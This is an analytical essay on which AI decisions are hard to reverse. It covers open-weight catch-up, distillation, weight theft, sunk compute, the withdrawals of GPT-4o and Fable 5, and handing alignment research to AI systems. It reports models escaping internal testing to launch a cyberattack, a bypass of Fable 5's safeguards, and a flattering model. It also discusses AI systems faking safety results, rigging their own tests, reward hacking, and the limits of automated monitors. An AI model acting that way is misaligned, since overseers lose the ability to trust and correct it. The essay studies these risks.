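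Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, trailed the best closed models by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day in that period, it took the best open-weight model then available and looked for the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better on an index that combines many benchmarks.

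This is a generous test, because an open-weight model counts as having caught up if it scores higher in only 5% of statistical resamples. If it must have the higher score outright, the gap grows to six months. For example, the Chinese company Moonshot published Kimi K2.6 in April 2026 with a score of 151.6. It scored above GPT-5 (150.0), then eight months old, but below Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), then five months old.

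Estimates for narrower skills, listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, are somewhat longer.

| What Epoch AI measured | How far open-weight models trail |
|---|---|
| General capability, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| General capability, January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
| Cyber capabilities, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly, September 2026 | about 7 months |

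Once an open-weight model reaches a given level of capability, nobody can make that level scarce again. These figures therefore count against any plan that needs a capability to stay with a few careful developers for two years.

But the measured gap starts at a closed model's release, and its developer may have had the model for months by then. Epoch AI notes that leading companies don't always release their most capable models, and that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, so the true gap may be larger. The gap also varies widely around the average. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* finds that, on a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks, an open model took more than a year to match GPT-4. DeepSeek-R1, the first really capable open reasoning model, came only four months after OpenAI's o1-preview, though it hadn't fully caught up.

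We also can't tell from the gap why the followers caught up. They may have made the same discoveries themselves, or they may have copied, for example by distillation, which means training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of those exchanges. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

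Anthropic competes with these companies and supports the export controls that it says they undermine, so it is not a neutral source. However, US security agencies made a broader accusation that September. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that they named six companies and dated the campaigns to at least late 2024. CyberScoop quotes the agencies as calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. TechRadar reports that the Chinese Embassy in Washington had denied earlier accusations. The reported numbers of accounts and exchanges don't show how much capability the companies gained.

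Distillation needs access to the stronger model, so a developer can block it by not releasing the model. If copying is the main reason followers are only four months behind, an unreleased capability would stay exclusive for much longer. If followers would have developed the capability on their own, withholding it makes little difference. Saunders also points out that a competitor who is close behind because it copied the leader won't necessarily be able to overtake.

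A rumour of a breakthrough may also be enough to make rivals train sooner, spend more or test less, even if they have never seen the model. Saunders warns against "racing your own shadow", meaning racing because the contest seems close without checking that it is. Einstein later said he would have done nothing had he known the Germans would fail to build a bomb. To reverse such a race, a developer has to convince its rivals that it has slowed down. Carlsmith adds that assuming they will never cooperate can itself prevent cooperation.

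### Stolen weights

Model weights can be stolen before their developer releases them. In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 of 5 on a scale from RAND, an American research institute. Level 3 is roughly enough to stop criminal groups, and the two levels above it are meant for attacks by states. According to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, the newspaper cited two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify the report. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, reports that experts are urging stronger safeguards, more government oversight and more investment in protecting the models.

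A security level measures how exposed the weights are, not whether anyone has taken them. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) mentions the prosecution of a former Google engineer, indicted in 2024 for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, but that case concerns knowledge, not weights. A state that had stolen weights would have good reason to keep quiet, so the lack of a public case of weight theft is only weak reassurance.

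Theft of model weights is a state risk, meaning that the danger accumulates for as long as the weights exist. If the chance of theft were 2% a month, the cumulative chance would reach 21.5% after a year. Only the developer can prevent a theft. Deleting the weights stops the risk from accumulating, but nobody can reverse a theft that has already happened.

The thief still needs enough hardware to run the model, and the advantage fades. If published models reach the same level within four to seven months, the thief gets the capability only that much earlier. Those months still matter if the developer was counting on them to fix vulnerabilities that the model had found.

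### Money spent in advance

Developers pay for data centres years before they know what the models trained in them will be like. In November 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. Anthropic has agreed to a compute partnership with SpaceX and expects the deal to increase its capacity substantially.

Spending on infrastructure for frontier models makes it more expensive to stop later. Suppose a data centre costs 100 to build and 30 to run over its lifetime, and would earn 150 from ever more capable models. Before construction, the company expects a profit of 20, so it should cancel if it puts the expected harm from those models above 20. After construction, the 100 can't be recovered, and stopping would give up 120 in earnings after running costs. The company will now go ahead unless it puts the harm above 120, though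 its view of the danger hasn't changed.

That wrongly assumes the data centre has no other use. Saunders thinks it unrealistic to shut down an AI company, but quite realistic to redirect its work towards products and towards making models of fixed capability more reliable. If the data centre could earn 110 this way, giving up more capable models would cost 40 instead of 120. The company could move the computers to such work fairly quickly and without government help. Its investors might object, particularly if they had paid for growth that only stronger models would bring.

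A total like Altman's overstates the lock-in in one respect, because it doesn't separate computing power for training stronger models from computing power for serving existing ones. Companies can also renegotiate multi-year commitments. The total does show how much revenue a developer has to find, and a developer that needs that much revenue will want reasons to believe its next model is safe.

People also get locked into projects. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project once it was clear that Germany would not get the bomb. Most of his colleagues stayed, although the original reason for the project no longer applied. Saunders therefore wants companies in a race to write down in advance when they would stop, for example if their lead became so large that they no longer needed to hurry.

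### Why a cautious developer might build anyway

A developer that holds back also loses something, and the best-known version of this argument is in Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023). It argues that some of the most serious safety problems may appear only in systems close to human ability, and that some safety methods work only on large models. If the most careful researchers worked only on models far behind the frontier, they would be studying the wrong systems. Anthropic concedes that its work might speed up a dangerous technology. It has elsewhere called its position a calculated bet that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave the frontier to others.

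Building a frontier model doesn't have to lead straight to release. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research, releasing a version only when the gap to the public state of the art had narrowed. OpenAI and Anthropic also both paused some of their training in 2026, so stopping is still possible after large investments.

The encryption discoveries also support the case for building frontier models. If the weaknesses have always existed, somebody was likely to find them eventually, and it was better for the finders to warn the government than to sell what they knew. A company without a frontier model could not have given that warning.

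The research argument is harder to assess. Researchers outside the leading companies can already study open-weight models that are four to seven months behind the frontier, which may be close enough for much safety work. But these models aren't enough for studying problems that first appear in the newest models, or for testing changes to how the newest models are trained. Carlsmith notes that a developer can also leave the race and keep producing safety research for everyone, though it would fall behind the frontier.

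Saunders saw employees influence safety policy at OpenAI. An early draft of the company's safety framework did not say whether it would release models it rated a critical risk. He and several colleagues argued for a commitment not to release high-risk or critical-risk models unless the company could first reduce the risk, and OpenAI adopted one. But the chief executive kept the final decision, and many or all of those who had spoken up later left. So people who care about safety can change a frontier company's rules, but the rules aren't worth much unless those people stay.

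### Is building the point of no return?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California, rejects the bet. Its founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and president Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence built with anything like present methods, so even a careful developer would fail. They also think there would be no second attempt. On this view, withholding such a system from the public would not make it safe, because it could act while its developers were still training or testing it.

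A much milder version of this has already happened. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, detected an autonomous cyberattack. Days later OpenAI revealed that its models had carried it out. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the models as having escaped internal testing. The incident shows that an unreleased model can affect the outside world, but not that building one is irreversible, since Hugging Face survived and OpenAI could still switch its models off.

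An example from Carlsmith helps to locate the disagreement. He imagines two rivals, each able to rush towards superintelligence. If you build it first, the risk of extinction is 50%. If your rival does, the risk is 60%, and if neither of you rushes, it falls to 10%. Let q be the probability that your rival rushes even if you hold back. The risk from holding back is then

60% × q + 10% × (1 − q)

This equals 50% when q is 80%, so if all you care about is avoiding extinction, you should build only if your rival is more than 80% likely to go ahead anyway. With a bigger safety advantage, say a 30% risk if you build first, the threshold drops to 40%.

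Anthropic's argument therefore assumes that others will very probably build powerful AI regardless, and that a careful developer is considerably safer than its rivals. MIRI mainly disputes the second assumption. If the risk were 95% whoever built it, holding back would be better for any q below 100%, and at 100% it would make no difference. MIRI's case for holding back therefore works even if a halt is unlikely, but it assumes that no developer, however careful, will learn to align a superintelligence in time. If that is wrong, a careful developer that stays out may leave the frontier to a less careful one.

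The first assumption also has a weakness, because building frontier models can change q. Each new model gives rivals something to copy or fear and makes investors more willing to fund the next one. A developer that builds because it thinks AI is coming regardless therefore makes that somewhat more likely. The size of this effect depends on how many competitors are close behind. It may be small when several companies are within a few months of each other, but not for the first company to show that something is possible.

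Most frontier models are not superintelligences, and people have survived all of them so far. A developer could accept everything MIRI believes about superintelligence and still build weaker systems, provided it could tell when to stop and would then be able to stop. Saunders expects companies to face the decision of whether to stop repeatedly, each time gambling on whether the new system has become dangerous. Barnett and Scher, who work at MIRI, want governments to prepare the means for an international halt before anyone needs it. Carlsmith also wants to build the means to halt, but thinks technical safety work should continue alongside. Some opponents of restraint admit that humanity might need to slow down to survive. Carlsmith objects that "our plan is to die" if that turns out to be the case.

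## What does deploying AI widely rule out later?

Developers can stop building new models and leave the existing ones in service. But if a model already in use turns out to be dangerous, someone has to withdraw it. How hard that is depends mostly on how the developer deployed it and who has come to rely on it.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can easily change it but know too little about its effects to see what needs changing. By the time the effects are clear, the technology has become part of the economy and daily life, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge wanted people to choose technologies they could correct later, because he didn't expect better forecasting to solve the problem.

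*Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) gives two examples of early technology choices that were hard to reverse. In the early twentieth century, some cars ran on petrol and others on electricity, and petrol cars became dominant. People have known for decades that petrol cars pollute more, but many drivers have switched only recently. In nuclear power, heavy-water reactors were initially cheaper to run than light-water reactors and probably safer, but nuclear submarines used light-water reactors, and private companies then built on that work. Other designs fell behind, which made it costly to return to them.

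Gans also describes how governments successfully moved industry away from leaded petrol and ozone-damaging refrigerants, even though the alternatives cost more at the time. Regulation had encouraged the research that made those alternatives workable. So Collingridge's dilemma is a tendency that a society can escape if it has a usable substitute.

### Five forms of deployment

Some forms of AI deployment fit this pattern better than others. A company can switch off a chatbot in an evening, which nobody could do with every petrol car. The table lists five forms of deployment, roughly from easiest to hardest to undo.

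| Form of deployment | What makes it hard to undo | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Limited testing with a few chosen users | Very little, apart from what the testers have learned | The developer can close the accounts |
| A hosted service that people use over the internet | Habit, attachment, revenue and public protest | The developer can switch the model off within hours |
| Integration into firms and public bodies | Contracts, rebuilt processes and lost skills | Customers can change models or return to older methods, over months or years |
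| Autonomous agents acting on outside systems | Effects on data and property that belong to other people | The developer can stop the agent, but others have to repair the damage |
| Published weights | Copies on machines the developer doesn't control | Websites can stop offering the model, but nobody can collect the copies |

An AI system gradually becomes harder to remove as an organization builds its work around it. If a hospital gives an AI system the job of sorting referrals, the staff who used to do it can take it back in the first month. A few years later, some of them will have left, the hospital will have trained no successors, and its forms and software will be designed around the AI. The hospital may also have signed a contract for several more years. It could still go back, but it would have to hire and train people first and keep sorting referrals in the meantime.

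An organisation can even depend on a model it never bought. *Total Recall*, advice for businesses from the analyst firm Forrester, points out that a company's suppliers may have built the model into their products. It advises companies to ask which models their suppliers use and whether the suppliers have tested a replacement.

In Tewari's model of firms adopting AI, an installed system captures only a fraction ρ of later progress unless the firm pays for integration again. If a firm installs the best available AI at 100, the best later reaches 200, and ρ is 0.3, the firm's system improves only to 130. Tewari is writing about usefulness, but the same could happen with safety. A firm that has built its processes around the quirks of one model may keep using it long after a safer one is available. A modular system, in which the firm can replace the model without rebuilding everything around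 it, has a higher ρ and is easier to correct.

A developer can stop an agent as quickly as it can stop a chatbot, but this doesn't reverse a payment the agent has made or restore a file it has deleted. In 2026, AI agents got into other organisations' systems, and the agents' developers could not simply undo what the agents had done there.

The order in the table is only rough. An agent that books meeting rooms is much easier to withdraw than a benefits system that a ministry has run on AI for ten years.

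### Why use is not yet dependence

In October 2025 Sam Altman said that 800 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The share of businesses telling the US Census Bureau that they use AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok reported in August 2026.

These figures measure use, which is different from dependence, or what users would lose if they had to switch from a service to their best alternative. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a recipe every day uses it a lot but could open a cookbook instead. A small firm that has let its only programmer go because an AI agent writes its software may be unable to carry on without AI agents. That firm counts the same under the Census question as a firm where one employee occasionally drafts an email with a chatbot.

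Businesses seem fairly willing to switch between models. *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's most powerful general model, made up only 6% of the tokens (the units of text AI companies charge for) that businesses bought from Anthropic, and 11.4% of their spending on its models. One explanation is that firms won't pay extra for the best model when a cheaper one is good enough.

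A firm that can choose among five AI suppliers may still depend heavily on having at least one of them. Its dependence on a single model matters if a developer needs to withdraw that model. If a safety plan's fallback is to switch off every model above some level of capability, the firm's dependence on all of those models together matters instead. That dependence could be much larger, but nobody has tested whether it is.

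### How OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o twice

OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, calculates that it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. During that time OpenAI corrected the model at least once, by rolling back an April 2025 update that had made it too flattering and agreeable.

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o for most users. The company told the news site VentureBeat that GPT-5 would replace all the other models in ChatGPT "so users don't have to pick depending on each task" (*ChatGPT users dismayed as OpenAI pulls popular models GPT-4o, o3 and more*). Users protested within hours under the hashtag #keep4o.

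Altman gave way the next day, saying on Reddit that GPT-4o would return for Plus subscribers and that OpenAI would watch how much they used it to decide how long to keep it (Willison, 2025). On 12 August he announced that all paying users had it back, and he promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever retired it. According to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, he seemed a bit surprised by the reaction. Altman wrote that people's attachment to particular models felt "different and stronger" than attachment to earlier technologies, and that suddenly removing models people used in their work had been a mistake.

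On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said it had earlier restored the model because some paying users needed more time to move their work and preferred its warmth and conversational style. According to OpenAI, newer models now had a better personality and more ways to customise it, and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. If that share is of about 800 million users, it amounts to about 800,000 people.

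Users protested again. Fortune (2026) reported that a podcast with Altman as a guest was receiving thousands of messages about the model. This time OpenAI went ahead, 15 days after the announcement and 190 days after its first attempt.

The withdrawal was more final for users than for OpenAI, which could presumably bring the model back. Wu notes that OpenAI removed the regularly updated version of GPT-4o from its programming interface on 17 February. Software developers could still use older fixed versions there, but the latest dated from November 2024, so anyone attached to the later model had lost it.

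It is hard to say how many people were seriously attached to GPT-4o. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English posts from the first nine days of the protest. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, 13% described depending on it for work or similar tasks, and 6% did both. One person had used it as a partner in a creative business and called its sudden loss "a huge blow". But the posts came from only 381 accounts, all using the protest's hashtag, so we can't generalise the percentages to all ChatGPT users. Still, the posts suggest that a fairly small group may be enough to make a very large company reverse a decision.

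Part of the anger was about how OpenAI removed the model. Lai argues that taking away people's choice helped turn private complaints into a campaign for users' rights, though the data show only an association. A developer can reduce that kind of opposition by giving notice, if it has time.

The case worries some people because users' attachment to GPT-4o may have come from the same qualities that made the model risky. OpenAI presented a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" as one of GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o, and in November 2025 a member of its technical staff called GPT-4o "an insufficiently aligned model". *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports a researcher's warning that a model optimised for emotional attunement can lead its users to oppose its withdrawal. This can happen without the model intending it, because some people will want to keep a model that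 was trained to please them.

However, OpenAI said it first removed the model for convenience, so the protest didn't overturn an announced safety decision. In September 2025, while the model was still available, the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system could move a sensitive or emotional conversation to another model, regardless of which one the user had chosen. A company that hosts its own model can restrict it in this way without withdrawing it.

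Users' attachment to GPT-4o delayed its retirement by about six months but did not prevent it. A delay that long hardly matters for a product update, but it would matter a great deal if the model were dangerous.

### Why Claude Fable 5 went dark for 18 days

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, along with Mythos 5, a version of the same underlying model that had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners. On 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government applied export controls to both. The order barred access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic cut off access for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

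This took less than five hours. Willison (2026) ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The model still answered just before 9:58 p.m., but at 9:59 p.m. the script received an error message with instructions to use an older model, Opus 4.8.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. When Anthropic tested other models, several weaker ones could identify the same vulnerabilities, and all of them could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it wasn't alone in its view. In Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), Katie Moussouris, a security executive who had seen Amazon's findings, describes the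 prompts as support for defensive work.

On 26 June the government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June it lifted the controls on Fable 5, and Anthropic reopened the model to users worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocked harmless programming requests more often.

Anthropic could have withdrawn the model itself but didn't want to. It objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over one narrow flaw. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that the company had resisted requests to take Fable off the market voluntarily. Anthropic may well have been right about the flaw, but a developer in its position has customers to keep, and Anthropic was also preparing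 to sell shares to the public. A plan that relies on withdrawing a hosted model therefore has to name someone both able and willing to do it.

Most users seem to have coped by switching to another model. Cosmic, which sells tools for managing web content, automatically moved its customers' agents to Opus 4.8 and says in *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back* that it had no downtime. The agents stayed on the older model until customers moved them back. Forrester thinks the suspension did businesses little harm because few had built Fable 5 into their products yet, and warns that a later suspension could do more.

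GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default for 451 days when OpenAI first withdrew it, while Fable 5 had been public for only three days when it was withdrawn. The longer-established model was harder to remove, as Collingridge would have expected. But the cases also differ in other ways. OpenAI chose to withdraw GPT-4o, a model that people felt close to, while Fable 5's developer was under a legal order it could not ignore. In both cases, users could switch to another model from the same developer.

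### What the suspension left behind

Access to Fable 5 was restored, but the order had reminded other countries that Washington could cut them off. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) describes politicians across Europe calling for "sovereign AI", meaning models, data and computers under their own countries' control. The French AI and Digital Council also called for greater European digital autonomy in *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). These demands create political support for more developers in more countries, which would make a later international halt harder to arrange.

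The suspension also gave users a reason to prefer models that nobody can switch off. Shares in Knowledge Atlas, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights, rose by more than 30% on the next trading day, when it also released a new model. Gordon (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, quotes the company's promise of frontier intelligence that is not "subject to withdrawal". If enough users switch to such models after a government recalls a hosted one, its later recalls will affect fewer people.

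Forrester advises American companies not to switch to foreign providers, which carry their own export-control and political risks. It recommends that they keep a list of every process that relies on a particular model and test replacements in advance. If companies did this, any single model would be easier to withdraw because their work could continue on another. These preparations would help much less if every provider had to stop at once.

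### A release that nobody could take back

Runway published the weights of Stable Diffusion 1.5, a model that generates images, in October 2022. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B, the collection of web images from which the model's training data was drawn, included more than 1,000 confirmed images of child sexual abuse. In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, he recommended that distributors withdraw, wherever feasible, models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 that lacked added safety measures.

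Runway's copy disappeared from Hugging Face in August 2024, 22 months after the release. Other people put copies back on the same site, and everyone who had already downloaded the model still had it.

Taking down the best-known copy of a published model still helps, because casual users may not look for another. The model also loses much of its appeal as better ones appear. But newer models don't reduce the risk when the old one is good enough to do the harm. For example, people can still use an image generator from 2022 to make abusive pictures.

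Developers can't recall published weights, which also protects users from losing a model. If OpenAI had published GPT-4o's weights, the people who wanted to keep it could have run it themselves or paid someone else to do so. A hospital in Europe that ran a downloaded model would not have lost it on 12 June. Publishing weights therefore gives everybody else an option that the developer loses, and some of those people will use it well.

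### The benefits that withdrawal would destroy

Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the US government to reverse its restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised it. Axios reports that the signatories worried the order could weaken American defences while foreign hackers kept similar tools. Moussouris added that any fix that removed the disputed ability would make the model less useful to defenders, who also need to find vulnerabilities and show that they are real.

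The benefits of wide use are a reason to deploy a model widely as well as a reason not to withdraw it. If thousands of organisations can use a capable model to find and repair their security weaknesses, attackers will have fewer to exploit when they get a comparable model. Those repairs remain even if the developer later withdraws the model, and nobody would want to undo them. Wide use also spreads gains in medicine, education and ordinary work beyond a few large companies, and it may reveal faults that testers missed.

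The more a service benefits its users, the more they lose if it is withdrawn, so continued use of a harmful technology does not always mean that people are trapped. In Gans's model, each successful round of research makes a technology more valuable, and people may then discover that it does harm. Suppose the technology is worth 1 after one round and 2 after two, and the harm amounts to 1.5. Society should abandon it after one round but keep it after two, because its value then exceeds the harm. Gans concludes that regulators may sometimes do better to improve the leading technology than to divide research among the alternatives, and that making developers liable for harm often works better than banning a technology in advance.

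His result depends on the harm being modest compared with the benefits. In the main version of his model, the harm never exceeds the value of two rounds of research. If the harm were 100, two more rounds would fall far short of offsetting it, and no court could collect damages of that size from a developer. The argument works well for a chatbot that sometimes gives bad advice, but not for a system that might cause a catastrophe, which society would need to be able to withdraw even if it were very valuable.

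Some of the benefits don't require wide deployment. Before Fable 5 existed, Anthropic gave selected institutions an earlier Mythos model so they could look for vulnerabilities, and Gordon reports that organisations in about 15 countries eventually had access. A programme of that size is far easier to end than a public service, but it leaves out most small firms, local hospitals and town councils, which attackers can also target and which usually have the fewest security staff.

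## What does handing work to AI systems rule out later?

Many plans for advanced AI include a handover, in which people give AI systems research or decisions that they no longer fully check. An AI developer can come to depend on its own models, much as a hospital comes to depend on a system that sorts its referrals, but the developer may also hand over the job of finding out whether those models are safe.

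### Why plans rely on AI researchers

The usual reason for handing alignment research to AI systems is that people doing it by hand will probably fall behind if AI systems do more and more of the research that makes AI more capable. *Automated AI R&D and AI alignment* notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Joe Carlsmith have all argued that alignment research needs help from AI systems. In *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* (2025), Carlsmith says that whether people can safely automate this research is basically the key question for solving alignment.

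*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) outlines one such plan. Developers first build AI agents that can do empirical alignment work, such as writing code and running experiments. They then confirm that the agents aren't scheming (strategically pursuing a hidden objective).

Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, thinks this indirect route is easier than aligning a superintelligence directly, because people can evaluate weaker systems more easily. In *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?*, he says even six months might be enough for the systems to finish the job, because at ten times human speed they would do about five years' work in that time.

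Ryan Greenblatt gives a less hopeful reason in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026). He expects developers who keep people in charge of every decision to become less and less competitive. He also doesn't expect anyone to be able to control sufficiently capable systems. If developers are in a great hurry and can't get more time, he thinks full deference is probably their best option, though he says it would carry huge risks and more time would be much better.

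Forethought, a research organisation, makes a more positive case for handing over decisions. It argues that, on several plausible views, a decision-making system should be judged by how good its decisions are, not by whether people had a democratic say in them. Greenblatt wants people to keep control of long-run choices that depend on values, such as how to govern the Earth.

### From assistant to unchecked researcher

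A handover usually happens in stages, and people can take back less at each one.

| Stage | What people still do | What people can take back |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Choose the question, plan the work and check the result | Nearly everything, since they could do the work themselves more slowly |
| Supervised researcher | Set the goal and review the finished project | Any result they have doubts about, if they have time to repeat the work |
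| Trusted on some tasks | Do the other tasks themselves | The trusted tasks, as long as somebody can still do them |
| Trusted on nearly everything | Give broad instructions and answer questions | Whatever the AI systems let them take back |

Most programmers who use AI are still at the first stage. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming tool, from October 2025 to April 2026. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it. Someone who planned the work can usually tell when the result isn't what they wanted.

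The second stage can turn into the third without anyone deciding it should. Clymer imagines AI agents that complete 10,000 research tasks a day, each of which would take a person four hours. If checking a task takes a tenth as long as doing it, the company needs 500 people checking for eight hours every day. With 50, it can check only a tenth of the work. Its staff may still approve every release, but they wouldn't know if the agents had faked their safety results.

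Clymer considers the handover complete once AI agents do most of a company's internal AI software research and human oversight makes little difference to safety. The handover may not happen on a specific date, as most irreversible commitments do, such as publishing a model's weights. A company that promises to think hard before handing over could therefore discover that the handover has already happened.

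Greenblatt's version of the last stage, full deference, goes further. AI systems do virtually all the work of building their successors, deal with outside threats such as rival AI projects, and make the strategic decisions. People no longer have any independent means of control, so they would be in trouble if the systems were seriously misaligned. He wants the systems to accept correction and shutdown through an official channel, but that too would depend on the systems being aligned.

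Switching the systems off would also not return the company to its earlier position. It would still have the code, training methods and newer models that the systems had produced, and would have to work out which of these it could trust. If the systems had been defending the company against outside threats, it would lose that defence.

### What happens to the warning signs

The option to turn back is useful only if people learn that something is wrong and act on it. Handing work to AI systems can make both less likely. Suppose that before a handover, people would notice 80% of serious problems and could stop 90% of those, or 72% of the total. If the handover reduced those rates to 40% and 50%, they would stop only 20%.

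People may not learn that an AI system is misaligned, because the systems that produce the evidence are the ones in doubt. For example, suppose people think there is a 10% chance that a research system is seriously misaligned. They give it a test that every aligned system passes and that a misaligned one passes 30% of the time. If the system passes, the chance that it is misaligned falls to about 3%.

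Now suppose the system designed the test and interpreted the results, so that a misaligned system would pass 95% of the time. A pass then leaves the chance of misalignment at about 9.5%, almost where it started. The two reports might look the same to a manager. A failed test would still be informative, because a system has little reason to invent evidence against itself.

Asking other AI systems to check the work helps if they make different mistakes. If ten reviewers each have an independent 50% chance of catching an error, all ten will miss it about once in a thousand times. But if they are copies that tend to miss the same errors, all ten may miss it half the time. Clymer therefore wants AI agents whose failures resemble each other no more than they resemble human failures. Otherwise, he warns, a single bad idea that a human observer might have objected to could spread through all of them.

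However, handing the checking to AI systems can also produce more evidence than people could collect. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026), about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. An automated monitor checked every action before it was taken and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month.

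A second system looked for problems afterwards. It flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of these went to people. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* gives the flagged share as one or two transcripts per 1,000. That would mean 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, and this system sent about one in every one or two million to people. Those 50 are presumably far more worth reading than a random 50, but only if the automated review checks for the right problems.

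### What happens to people's ability to step in

People who receive a warning must also be able to act on it. The most direct fallback is to do the research themselves, which takes skill and enough staff.

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), the company's employees usually start by carrying out tasks that someone else has specified. As they gain experience, they receive a goal and work out how to reach it, and the most senior decide which problems are worth working on. Claude can already match or outperform skilled people at running a well-specified experiment, but it is much weaker at choosing goals.

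Claude is therefore best at the work that beginners learn from. If companies stop hiring beginners, they will eventually run short of people who learned to judge research by doing it. Companies have a reason to keep training experts for now, since Anthropic's study of programming sessions found that Claude did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the subject. That reason will weaken if AI systems also become good at choosing goals.

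Even experts can struggle to keep up with the speed of AI systems. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck at the company. The obvious way to remove it is to review less. Greenblatt imagines AI systems working at perhaps 50 times human speed after full deference. If people took a week to discuss a worrying result, each system could do almost a year's work in the meantime. Pausing the systems for that week would prevent this, but managers may be reluctant to give up that much work over a vague suspicion.

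### If the first trusted system is wrong

All these plans assume that the first system people trust will deserve that trust. The system could instead be subtly misaligned, or well-intentioned but mistaken.

A subtly misaligned system might have no secret plan and only slightly favour results that look successful over results that are true. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* does not count isolated misbehaviour as scheming. One example is reward hacking, in which a system exploits the way people score its work instead of doing the task properly. A system could therefore pass every test for scheming and still be misaligned in this way.

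On easy-to-check tasks, such as making a program run faster, the fault would do little harm because people would catch it. On alignment research, the system might choose experiments that were likely to give reassuring answers. It would then use those answers to design the training of its successor, which might learn the same habit. If people became suspicious and asked the successor to investigate, they might be relying on a system with the same fault.

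A well-meaning system would tell people about any problem it noticed, but it might wrongly believe that a training method that works on small models also works on much larger ones. It would then honestly report that the next model was safe, and might persuade everyone. The system would notice a gradual failure, report it and change its mind, but if the method failed only in a model strong enough to do catastrophic harm, the system would discover its mistake too late to prevent that harm.

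The long-run risk depends on whether later systems correct the faults of earlier ones. Let e be the chance that a sound generation of AI systems builds a faulty successor, and c the chance that a faulty generation builds a sound one. If p is the chance that the present generation is faulty, the chance for the next is

p × (1 − c) + (1 − p) × e

Suppose the first generation is sound and e is 5%. If faults are never corrected, so that c is zero, the chance of a faulty system after ten further generations is 40%. If c is 10%, the chance is 27%, and if c is 50%, it is 9%. A mistaken system may well have a high c, because it wants to find its errors. A system that hides its faults on purpose has a c close to zero. (The formula ignores the harm that faulty systems do along the way.)

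Clymer compares the hopeful case to a ball in a bowl, which rolls back to the middle unless a nudge is hard enough to knock it out. He doesn't know whether alignment works this way, but he argues that AI systems could look for corrections as well as human researchers could, so handing work to them would not make matters worse. That is true only if the first system has no serious hidden fault.

### How good does a successor have to be?

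By Clymer's standard, a developer should hand over a task if the AI agents are both more capable and more trustworthy than the people they replace. He argues that human oversight is not always safer, because people can leak secrets, tamper with training data or make mistakes.

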